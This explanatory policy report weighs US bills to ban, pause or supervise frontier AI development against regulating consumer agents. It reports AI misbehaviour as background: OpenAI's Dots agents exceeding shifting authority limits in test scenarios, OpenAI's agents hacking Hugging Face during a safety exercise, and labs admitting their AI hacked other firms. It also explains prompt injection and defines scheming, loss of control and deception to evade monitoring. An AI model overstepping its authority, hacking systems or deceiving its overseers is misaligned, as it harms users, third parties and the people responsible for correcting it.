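# Restricting AI development or regulating AI products in use: the choice before the US Congress

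## From trained model to consumer agent, and where law can intervene

Bills before the United States Congress would regulate artificial intelligence (AI) in a wide range of ways. Some would ban or pause the development of the most capable systems. Others would put the companies that build those systems under federal supervision, or would regulate AI products according to what they do for their users. The disagreement is partly about which dangers matter most and partly about when the law should intervene, since an AI product goes through several stages before it reaches a customer and a law can apply at any of them.

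A *model* is the trained network before anyone builds it into a product. *Development* means designing, training and modifying a model. *Deployment* means putting it to use, either by releasing it to the public or by running it inside the company that made it. The *developer* is the company that trains or substantially modifies the model, and the *deployer* is whoever puts it to use. OpenAI is both for its own products, while a business that builds a customer-service agent on OpenAI's model is normally only a deployer. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, though each bill defines the term differently.

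### One product, from training to sale

OpenAI's Dots are a convenient example because the company has documented most of the steps that led to them. Dots are personal agents, consumer products in which a model acts through the user's accounts. The Associated Press distinguished agents from chatbots in a story that ABC News ran as *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). A chatbot can help someone draft an email, while an agent can, at least in theory, receive a colleague's message, work out a reply and send it.

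At launch, Dots ran on GPT-6 Astra. Such a model starts as a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In *pretraining*, the developer runs a vast amount of text and other data through the network and adjusts the weights to improve its predictions of what comes next. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. Lawmakers often use it as a stand-in for capability because a company can estimate it before anyone knows what the finished model can do. Little public detail exists on Astra's pretraining. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, has only a few lines on it, which mention diverse datasets and filtering meant partly to reduce personal information.

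A network fresh from pretraining can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further. OpenAI trained Astra partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This taught the model to reason at length before answering. OpenAI also trained Astra to resist malicious instructions generated by another AI system, and built in stricter limits for users under 18. Much of what a customer would consider a product's safety features is therefore added during development.

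OpenAI's staff used Astra before the public did, a stage called *internal deployment*. The company had determined that the model might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, a policy it wrote for itself. Given suitable tools, a model at that level can find unknown security flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing each step. The policy requires safeguards at that level even when no outsider has access. OpenAI encrypted the saved copies of the model, monitored all of its work with tools, and required it to pass tests of its behaviour before internal use. It also restricted use at first, then made Astra more widely available to staff as a coding agent, and it paused internal work that did not meet the new standards.

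Public release followed on September 3, 2026. OpenAI keeps the weights on its own computers and sells access to the model, so it can still change or withdraw it. Some developers publish the weights instead. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run and alter such an *open-weight model*, and the developer has no practical way to recall it.

OpenAI released dots on September 29 and described them as built on "existing model and agent capabilities", powered by the Astra model. It turned the model into this product mostly by adding software around it, which engineers call a harness. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, connections to the user's apps, a setting that guides how long it keeps working, and a policy on when it must ask for confirmation.

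That change was large enough for OpenAI to test the combination again. An agent that reads incoming email is exposed to *prompt injection*, in which text placed in the material it reads causes it to follow someone other than its user. In 100 simulated runs containing 16,600 attack emails, OpenAI recorded no successful attack. Dots did less well in another test, where they worked through a chain of related tasks while the limits of their authority shifted, often without anyone telling them. They went moderately beyond those limits in 8.6% of samples when there were five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% when there were ten. None of these cases was severe, and the figures come from scenarios that OpenAI designed, so they are not rates for ordinary use. But the problem grew with the length of the work, and nobody could have inferred that from the amount of compute used in training.

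The product kept changing after launch. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) record a new model, GPT-6.1 Terra, on October 26, and a trial two days later that let some American subscribers text their Dot and receive unprompted texts from it. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in November OpenAI began routing different Dots tasks to different models, including Terra. So about two months after launch, some tasks ran on a model that OpenAI had not released when it published its September tests of Dots. OpenAI released two more models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, later in November.

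### Where a law can attach

The table is in the same order, from chips to customers. In the second row, a *threshold* is the level of compute, cost, revenue or measured ability above which a legal duty applies.

| Point | What a law can do there | What lawmakers have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Computing inputs | Restrict the sale or export of advanced chips, or require reports on large data centres | Which chips matter, and how to identify the real buyer |
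| Training | Ban training runs above a threshold, or require a licence or notice for them | How to count the compute, including what later training uses |
| Measured capability | Impose duties once a model shows a dangerous skill, such as autonomous hacking | Which tests count, and who runs them |
| Internal use | Require security, monitoring or reports before staff use a new model | How an outsider would learn that the model exists |
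| Public release | Require testing, a published safety document or official approval first | Whether an update, or a new set of tools, is a new release |
| Particular uses | Set conditions for products that spend money, send messages or serve children, whatever model they run on | Which products fall under the rule |
| Harm | Make someone pay compensation or a penalty | Whether the developer, the deployer, the user or an outside attacker is responsible |

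A duty can also continue after release. *Post-market monitoring* requires a company to watch its product in use, report serious incidents and correct faults.

The dates of Astra and Dots show that these points are not interchangeable. OpenAI says the launch on September 29 involved no new model. A law that covered only training runs, or only a model's first release, would therefore not have applied to the launch, which let subscribers give Astra ongoing work in their own accounts. A law on consumer agents would not have covered Astra before September, even though OpenAI's staff were already working with a model that might be able to break into well-defended systems unaided.

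Few companies train frontier models, so officials who intervene early have fewer companies to oversee, and they can act before anyone is hurt. But they must decide with less knowledge of what the model will do and who will use it. Officials who regulate uses and harms can draw on real experience, but some of that experience will come from people being injured, and there are many more products to watch.

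### The agents on sale in December 2026

OpenAI first offered Dots to adults on its Pro plans, which start at $100 a month, and on one business plan. On December 2 it extended them to the $20 Plus plan and to Europe. Forlini reports that they can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts and services the user connects. They also act unprompted. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a dot that notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. Users set what their dot may do on its own. For connected apps more generally, OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes a card that may appear before an action runs, with buttons to allow or deny it. OpenAI does not appear to have published a user count for Dots.

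Meta launched its agent, Muse, in the United States on September 8. It has a free tier and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month, and people message it in its own app or in WhatsApp. In its launch statement, Meta (2026) said that Muse can open a browser, fill out forms, book travel and negotiate for the user, and that it keeps working after the user closes the app. It can connect to email, calendar, payment, health, shopping and smart home accounts, according to Fox Business' *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent*. It can pay with a single-use card number generated by the payment company Stripe. Meta keeps passwords and card details in separate storage, so Muse can use them without access to their contents.

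Muse's users can let it read their mail without letting it send any. A separate system, Sentinel, allows each action Muse proposes, blocks it, or sends it to the user for approval. Meta says Muse needs the user's consent to send emails or make purchases. More approvals do not always mean more safety, because people who must approve every small step may start approving by reflex, as Meta's executives acknowledged in Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Muse therefore lets lower-risk tasks proceed if the user has authorised them before.

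Muse has the best public numbers of the three. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts in the first month and a half, according to *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (CNA, 2026). The figure had passed 11 million by November 9, according to *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks* (Ingham, 2026). Fewer people use it regularly. Internal data in The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* showed that just over 3 million people were giving Muse at least one instruction a week a few weeks after launch. In October Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that a quarter of adopters used it daily. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase of more than $200. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when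 Muse helps them complete a sale.

The third agent, Instinct, comes from a startup of the same name that is about a year old. It uses its own virtual phone and computer to plan trips, order groceries and cancel forgotten subscriptions, and the company has added help with tasks that involve phone calls, such as making doctor's appointments. The agent was still in early access on September 28, when the company announced $1 billion in new funding at a $10 billion valuation (Dotson, 2026, *Everyday personal AI assistant startup Instinct raises $1B at $10B valuation*).

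An interview with the founder, Noah Shinn, published in Chinese as 虎嗅网's *个人Agent公司Instinct完成10亿美元C轮融资，估值100亿美元* (2026), gives more detail. Instinct has no app, so people text, phone or email the agent. It can use their bank cards and read the verification codes that websites send to confirm a customer's identity. New users needed an invitation, yet the user base was growing by 10% to 11% a day. Purchases through the agent were running at more than $1 billion a year, about half of them for travel. Growth at that rate doubles the user base roughly every week, which no product sustains for long. Without a starting figure, the rate is also little help in estimating how many people use Instinct.

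### What Congress can do, and what it has done so far

A federal law begins as a bill in the House of Representatives or the Senate. The bill goes to a committee, where most bills stall. If the committee approves it, the full chamber can vote, though most bills in the Senate first need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate. Both chambers must pass the same text. The president then signs or vetoes it, and two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto. A bill that becomes law is called a *statute*. Congress often leaves the details to an agency, which writes *rules* under the authority the statute gives it, usually after publishing a draft and inviting comments. Rules also bind companies, but a court can strike one down if the agency exceeded its authority. Rules are attractive for AI because an agency could revise a compute threshold, for example, without a new vote in Congress. A federal statute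 can also displace state laws on the same subject, which lawyers call *preemption*.

The current Congress, the 119th, ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then expires. Sponsors can reintroduce their bills in the 120th Congress, which convenes that month with Democrats in control of both chambers.

As of early December 2026, no federal statute deals specifically with frontier model development or consumer agents. Bills on AI safety are still in committee, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Export controls already restrict sales of advanced chips abroad, and general laws on product liability and deceptive business practices apply to AI companies as they do to others. But these laws were not written to address frontier model development or consumer agents. Nuala O'Connor, a specialist in technology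 governance, told Newsweek it was uncertain whether any legal mechanism exists for an industry-wide federal pause on development. O'Connor thought restraints might instead focus on harms, or build on existing law such as product liability and export controls.

*Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reported in September that more lawmakers were willing to regulate AI development, though perhaps not quickly. The most prominent proposals target models that nobody has built yet. Senator Bernie Sanders, for instance, wants to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. Meanwhile, millions of people have set up agents that run on existing models and can read their email and spend their money. Congress has to decide whether to restrict the building of future models, regulate the products already in use, or do both, and which to do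 first.

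## The case for banning or pausing development

People who favour a ban or a pause want legal limits in place before a dangerous model exists. The fullest version of their position in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced it on September 3, 2026 and introduced it on September 23. An older bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, responds to some of the same fears. It would let training continue but require developers to submit their models to federal testing.

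### Why act before there is a product

The argument starts with the risk that AI could cause irreversible harm. Much of the law on dangerous products acts after the fact. A product injures people, a court makes the company pay, and other companies become more careful. This is tolerable when the injuries are limited and the courts still exist afterwards. Sanders, in *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, described a "very real fear" that a superintelligent AI could replace humans in controlling the planet. He has also told reporters that AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of the Chernobyl nuclear disaster or a global pandemic, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Humanity would survive a disaster like Chernobyl, but compensation could not undo the harm.

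People can support a ban or pause even if they think catastrophe is unlikely, as long as they think the risk is high enough to justify a large sacrifice. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI who supports the bill, said that superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking personally, went further and called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. Both statements appear in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down'’* (2026). They are good evidence that some people inside the leading companies share the fear, but much weaker evidence of how likely a catastrophe is.

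In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) complained that the proposal concentrates on hypothetical future risks and neglects current ones. Supporters can answer that waiting for evidence from an irreversible disaster would be too late. They then need other evidence, and the sponsors rely on smaller incidents. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders cites admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their AI had hacked into other companies' systems. It also cites the use of AI to create new viruses, and argues that this could lead to bioweapons that might kill tens of millions. The incidents are real warnings, but the sponsors are inferring the risk of mass death from them.

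Harm can also come before any sale. One incident behind the bill is the breach of the AI company Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents hacked during a safety exercise. No rule on consumer products would have applied to it. Supporters also worry about recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI designs better AI, which then does the same. This process would be slower and would take place almost entirely inside companies. On November 5, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. The next day Casar posted "Ban RSI", according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). METR's estimate suggests that a good deal can change inside a company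 before its customers see anything, though it is not evidence that the process has run out of control.

Another argument for a ban is that a finished model is a file that can be stolen. A thief who copies it gets the result of a very expensive training run without having to repeat the run. As with an open-weight model, a later order to withdraw it does nothing about the copies that other people hold. The sponsors did not make this argument in their September 3 announcement, but it fits parts of their bill, which would ban possession as well as development. Under the original plan, federal officials would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Still, the danger of theft is at least as good a reason to require strict security around model weights. It supports a ban only for models so dangerous that no realistic security would be enough.

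Frontier training runs need so many chips and so much electricity that only a few companies can do them, and supporters can also point out that a few developers are easier to inspect than millions of users. Sanders has already tried to use this dependence on hardware to slow development with the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), introduced in March, which would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes laws to protect the public from AI's dangers. The method is blunt, because data centres also run finished models for customers. A moratorium would restrict ordinary use too, while companies could go on training in the data centres they already have. If the cost of training a dangerous model falls far enough, there will also be many more companies to inspect.

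The last premise comes from the companies themselves. Sanders says their leaders acknowledge that they do not fully understand the technology and are losing control of it. He concludes that letting them make it more advanced would be irresponsible. His office also quotes promises by Meta to "stop development" and by OpenAI to "halt further development" if a system went beyond what they could operate safely. Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023.

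The sponsors say none of these companies has taken meaningful steps to honour those words. That is too strong for OpenAI, which restricted Astra before release and paused some internal work. But OpenAI wrote the standard, judged whether it had met it, and then released the model. Casar makes a narrower complaint that is harder to answer. He says letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

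Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* mentions that some people see talk of doom as a form of advertising. A developer may benefit if investors believe its product is frighteningly powerful, but it is less clear how it would benefit from admitting that its agents broke into someone else's computers.

### What the Sanders–Casar bill would ban

The bill defines superintelligence in two ways and would ban any system that meets either definition. The wording changed between Sanders and Casar's September 3 summary and the bill introduced on September 23. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the introduced bill and the sponsors' new section-by-section summary.

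| Provision | Summary of September 3 | Bill introduced on September 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence, by comparison with people | Matches or exceeds human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks | Exceeds human performance in most domains or tasks |
| Superintelligence, by danger | Can plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government | Can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity |
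| Warning signs | Dangerous capabilities that a new agency would monitor and have removed | Six "precursor characteristics", any one of which makes a system illegal |
| What the pause covers | "Advanced AI", with no figure | Systems trained with 10^25 operations or more |
| Regulator | An unnamed cabinet-level agency | A Department of Artificial Intelligence, which would issue charters to companies |

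The later bill's comparison with people is narrower. A system that only matched people at a broad range of tasks could have met the September 3 definition but would not meet the later one. The danger test does not depend on general intelligence, so a system that was worse than people at most things would still be illegal if it could plan and carry out humanity's destruction.

By contrast, the precursor rule is probably the broadest part of the bill. According to Reason, precursor characteristics are those that "could lead to" superintelligence, and no person may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of the six listed. The rule covers internal deployment as well as public release. The first characteristic is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others are the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers, to help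 design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. The September 3 announcement had said that systems with dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, would be banned, but it did not include such a list. Reason argues that, by the sponsors' account, today's frontier models already have some of these traits.

The case for banning precursors follows from the argument about irreversibility. If a company could lawfully build everything short of superintelligence, officials would have to recognise the last step just before someone took it. A ban on earlier steps leaves room for error. But "could lead to" is an open-ended test, and a capability that helps a model attack computers is also useful to people defending them.

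Another difficulty is that developers often find out what a model can do only after they have trained it. A company might submit a careful plan, train the model, and then discover in testing that it deceives people. The company would then possess a system the bill forbids. The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness in criminal law usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so a company that stopped and reported its discovery would be in a much better position than one that carried on. But its researchers might reasonably want that written into the law before they ran the test. Otherwise the bill could discourage the testing that reveals the danger.

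The maximum prison term is 20 years. The September 3 summary also proposed a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced and permanent dissolution. The sponsors compare these penalties to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. If they are right about the danger, an ordinary fine would be inadequate, because a company expecting enormous gains could pay it and carry on. But penalties this severe would also discourage useful research near the legal boundary if the definitions cover harmless work.

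### How the pause would work, and what it would cost

The pause would begin as soon as the bill became law. It would cover work on systems at or above 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). It would end once the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. From then on, anyone developing or selling advanced AI would have to hold a charter issued by the department. A chartered company would have to submit a plan before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. A board of outside experts would advise the department on the science.

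The bill combines a permanent ban on superintelligence and its precursors with a temporary pause on other advanced systems, followed by a licensing regime. The pause has no end date, and its length would depend on politics as much as on safety. Members of Congress who liked the pause could prolong it by withholding money for staff. A president who disliked it would have good reason to end it quickly by filling the posts and issuing lenient rules. The bill's supporters would presumably regard that as a failure, even though the pause would have ended under the bill's own terms.

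Calls for a pause predate this bill. In 2023 more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists asked laboratories to pause development for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. No government imposed one. The usual objection, then as now, is that a pause delays benefits along with dangers, an argument made by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, among others. If a more capable model would have sped up the search for a treatment, the delay harms people who needed it, and their harm goes unrecorded, unlike that of accident victims.

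Casar replies that the bill would not pause all AI, and says he is excited about AI's potential for "medical breakthroughs". This partly answers the objection, because researchers could keep using systems below the threshold, and a specialised tool for predicting how a drug behaves may need far less compute than a general-purpose model. But the reply fails if the biggest gains come from general models that can run a whole research project, because the ability to automate research is close to what the sponsors most want to prevent. The benefits lost to a pause therefore depend on how much useful and dangerous capabilities overlap, and in AI research itself the overlap seems large.

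### If only the United States stops

President Trump, who regards AI as a race, said at the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot". Marcus, who shares many of the sponsors' worries, thinks a permanent ban by one country would guarantee "leaving the US behind". Casar has acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, resist a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement.

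In a statement that Stan quotes, Sanders compares the AI race to driving at a cliff, where slowing down is not enough and the driver has to "hit the brakes". The underlying disagreement is about whether anyone can control a superintelligence. If nobody can, the country that builds it first gains nothing, and being ahead only brings the disaster sooner. If its builders can control it, being second could be very dangerous, since the winner might gain a decisive military advantage. Someone who is unsure has to weigh both possibilities, and a domestic ban reduces the first danger but may increase the second.

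The sponsors' bill would have the new department work with the State Department towards international agreements banning superintelligence, and the September 3 summary adds export controls to stop its development abroad. Sanders has urged Trump to negotiate limits with President Xi Jinping. Some industry leaders have also expressed conditional support. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Sanders's office cites Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said in January that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were pausing too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did.

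These statements are useful to a negotiator, but they offer less support for the bill, because Hassabis and Amodei attached a condition that the bill does not. The domestic pause would start at once, whether or not China had agreed to anything. Supporters could say that a country with a lead can risk going first, and that stopping makes its offer credible. But stopping first would also give up some bargaining power, because China would get American restraint without having to offer anything in return.

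### A ban, or a test that a developer could pass

Several people who take extreme risks seriously have declined to back the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with "pushing Congress to act" but called for "a more measured approach". He has also asked for an enforceable and verifiable deal between Trump and Xi. Marcus would accept a temporary pause, even one lasting several years, and has wanted a federal AI agency since at least 2023. He mainly objects to a ban that only another act of Congress could lift.

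Marcus prefers a proposal from Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. It would let developers continue with narrow tools and with systems well below the frontier in software development, hacking and autonomy. Before building systems with greater combined intelligence, generality and autonomy, developers would have to demonstrate "with high assurance" to a capable independent authority that alignment, control and oversight were sufficient.

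In the short term, Aguirre's rule might stop much the same work as the Sanders–Casar bill, because it is doubtful that any developer could give high assurance about a superintelligence today. If safety research succeeds, a developer with convincing evidence could go ahead under Aguirre's rule but would have to persuade Congress under the ban. Aguirre's rule therefore gives companies a reason to pay for the research. Defenders of the ban can reply that the same incentive encourages companies to produce weak evidence and lobby the authority to accept it, and that a decision affecting everyone's survival belongs with elected legislators. Aguirre's rule looks better if the authority could tell good evidence from bad, which is far from certain at present. Marcus himself calls the bill naive about the difficulty of measuring AI systems, and Aguirre's authority would face the same difficulty.

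In a later interview, released on November 11, Casar proposed a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement for the new Congress to take up, and thought it might even attract Republicans. This would avoid the fight over a new cabinet department, but the bill would still need to define recursive self-improvement. The existing bill uses the term only once and doesn't define it.

Critics of licensing worry about the power it would give officials. Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI policy in 2025, objects to "a federally mandated veto point". Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the government could stop a company by refusing it a charter or withholding approval of a finished model. A department might refuse too often because it would fear blame for an accident but not for a product that never appeared. A president could also favour friendly companies, and Marcus warns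 that authoritarians could exploit the rules.

The sponsors generally reply that other industries are subject to safety regulation. Casar says cutting-edge AI is "less regulated than the average food truck". That is a fair argument for having rules, but it does not address the risk of abuse. Officials deciding whether a new model was safe would have much more discretion than food inspectors, who apply settled standards to well-understood hazards. The bill's critics therefore have reason to care about who appoints those officials and whether a company could appeal.

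### Federal testing under Hawley and Blumenthal

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), dated September 29, 2025, would set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program in the Energy Department, whose national laboratories design nuclear weapons and are accustomed to working in secret. The bill covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold for the Sanders–Casar pause.

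Developers of these systems would have to take part in the programme and hand over whatever material the department requested. That could include the model's code, training data and weights, and details of its architecture and training. Handing over the weights would give the government a working copy of the model, which testers could examine much more closely than they could through a public website. It would also create another place from which someone could steal the model, which is a problem for those who support early intervention because models can be stolen.

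The department would use the material to estimate the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents". These include a loss of human control, a foreign adversary using a system as a weapon, threats to critical infrastructure, and scheming, in which a system hides its abilities or aims from the people overseeing it. Testers would try to defeat the model's safeguards with the skill and resources of a serious attacker. The department would report the results to the developer and draw up options for permanent federal oversight. If superintelligence seemed likely, those options could include nationalisation.

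The bill would not forbid anyone to train a model, but it would bar them from deploying an advanced system in interstate or foreign commerce unless they had met the duties to take part and hand over material. The fine would be at least $1 million for each day of violation. This makes the bill partly a rule on development and partly a condition of selling the result. It offers less protection than the Sanders–Casar bill against an accident during training or internal use, because the prohibition would apply at release, when the accident might already have happened.

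The minimum fine of a million dollars a day is roughly what 300,000 customers on a $100-a-month plan pay. It would ruin a small developer and be a burden for a large one, and the burden would grow as the fines accumulated. The bar on deployment is likely to matter more to a company whose income depends on releasing new models.

Ball's phrase "veto point" describes this bill less well than the other. A company must participate before it can deploy a model, but the bill does not require a good result. A company that cooperated fully and received an alarming report could apparently still release the model. Officials might delay a release by repeatedly asking for more material, but they would have no general power to reject a system as unsafe. People who want a pause will see this limit as the bill's main defect. However, the bill would give Congress information that it now gets mostly from the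 companies, including evidence about whether a stronger law is necessary.

A proposal from Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, also includes an Energy Department programme of the same name, which would collect data on incidents such as loss of control, according to a summary by her office. The proposal would also require chatbot companies to protect children, so it would regulate some AI products in use as well as test the most powerful models.

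## The case for supervising frontier developers without a ban

Some members of Congress agree that frontier models could cause a catastrophe but want companies to keep building them. They would require the largest developers to publish safety plans, report incidents and open their records to outside auditors. The government could intervene when a particular model became an immediate danger. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wants officials to be able to shut such models down, but he also said that AI "is going to keep advancing, and it should" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue*, 2026).

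A ban requires Congress to decide now which capabilities are too dangerous for anyone to build, and the Sanders–Casar list of precursors shows how hard that is. Supervisors can wait for evidence about a specific model, which audits and incident reports would help them get. If the danger turns out to be smaller than people fear, the country will have given up little under supervision. But supervision works only if a danger develops slowly enough for somebody to notice it, report it and act, so it will not reassure people who expect a sudden and irreversible disaster.

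Companies have their own reason to want a statute, because the government has already intervened without one. In June the Trump administration effectively restricted deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls the result a de facto licensing scheme. No federal law on frontier models set out when officials could do this or how a company could object.

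The most detailed plan for supervision comes from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, who released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act in June. The draft was nearly 300 pages long, according to Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, and also covered jobs, research and cybersecurity. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed it. On July 23 Obernolte introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with Trahan among five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

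### Whom the FRONTIER Act covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. A company in a higher tier must also meet every requirement for the tiers below it.

| Tier | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
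| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion over the past 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; report on the risks of internal use; register with the government |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion over the same period | Hire a government-licensed organisation to assess whether its safety measures are good enough |

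The operations count includes the original training run and later training. The June draft set its upper tier by revenue alone, at more than $500 million. A company that spent billions on training before it had many customers could have fallen below that threshold, but the new test would probably cover it.

Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk", which the bill defines narrowly. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few things, such as helping someone make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

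Ordinary harm from a personal agent would fall well short of the bill's $1 billion figure. If attackers used prompt injection to make agents send $1,000 from each of 100,000 accounts, the loss would be $100 million. A company could therefore meet every duty about catastrophic risk and still sell an agent that regularly loses its customers' money, though the bill's supporters can reasonably say that other laws deal with theft.

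### What developers must publish and report

A large developer would have to publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it decides that a model might be catastrophically dangerous, how it tests for that, and how it uses the results when deciding whether to release the model or use it internally. The framework would also cover the security of model weights and the company's response to incidents. The deadline for publishing it would be a year after enactment or 90 days after the developer reached the large tier, whichever was later.

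Several developers already publish documents of this kind, including OpenAI with its Preparedness Framework. The bill would add a legal duty to follow them. A company that broke its own framework could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million a day for each violation, and a court could order it to comply. This partly answers Casar's complaint about voluntary commitments.

Holding developers to their own frameworks gives them a reason to promise less, since they would then have less to violate. A developer could weaken its framework and publish a justification up to 30 days afterwards. The bill's main protection against this is a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Secretary of Commerce would appoint. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to set minimum requirements for frameworks and would review them every year. Those minimums could be strict or close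 to what developers already do, depending on whether the Under Secretary is demanding or friendly to the companies.

Every frontier developer, including the smallest, would also have to publish a report before or when it releases a new model. The report would describe the model's intended uses, its restrictions and the results of any assessment of catastrophic risk. Developers would have to do the same for a "substantial modification", which can include a new feature that requires a fresh assessment of that risk. Whether the tools that came with Dots would count depends on criteria the Under Secretary has yet to write.

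A developer would have to tell the Under Secretary about a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one had occurred. If there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours. Critical incidents include theft of model weights, loss of control of a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. Incidents during internal use count, so the hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would probably have qualified as a loss of control.

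The draft had allowed 15 days to report most incidents. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that this matched California's law, while New York and Illinois had chosen 72 hours. Fifteen days is a long time if competitors have the same fault that let one company's agents escape.

Large developers would also send the Under Secretary a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. The incident reports would be confidential. From 2028, Congress and the president would get an annual report that aggregated the details of the incidents and left out the companies' names. Officials would learn much more than they do now, but customers still could not compare companies' records.

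According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the draft barred AI companies from retaliating against employees who reported violations of federal AI law. The FRONTIER Act has no such section. That leaves employees less protected as a source of information, including for auditors, who can only ask for a document after learning, or guessing, that it exists.

### Who audits, and what they may see

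The bill provides for two kinds of audit. Every large developer would hire an outside firm once a year to check whether it had followed its own framework. The firm would need relevant expertise but no government licence. Neither the developer nor the firm could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result.

A very large developer would also need an *independent verification organisation* (IVO), a private body licensed by the Under Secretary to judge whether a company's safety measures are adequate, even if the company has followed them perfectly. Under the draft, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would have issued the licences. Applicants would have to submit their proposed tests and methods and show that they were independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if an IVO's methods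 became obsolete.

The IVO would report at least once every six months and could choose to report more often. It could ask for unredacted documents and access to staff and systems. The developer could impose reasonable security rules, but the IVO would have to report any important limit on its access. Most of the sensitive material could therefore stay inside the company, whereas Hawley and Blumenthal's Energy Department programme could require developers to hand over their model weights. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after an incident.

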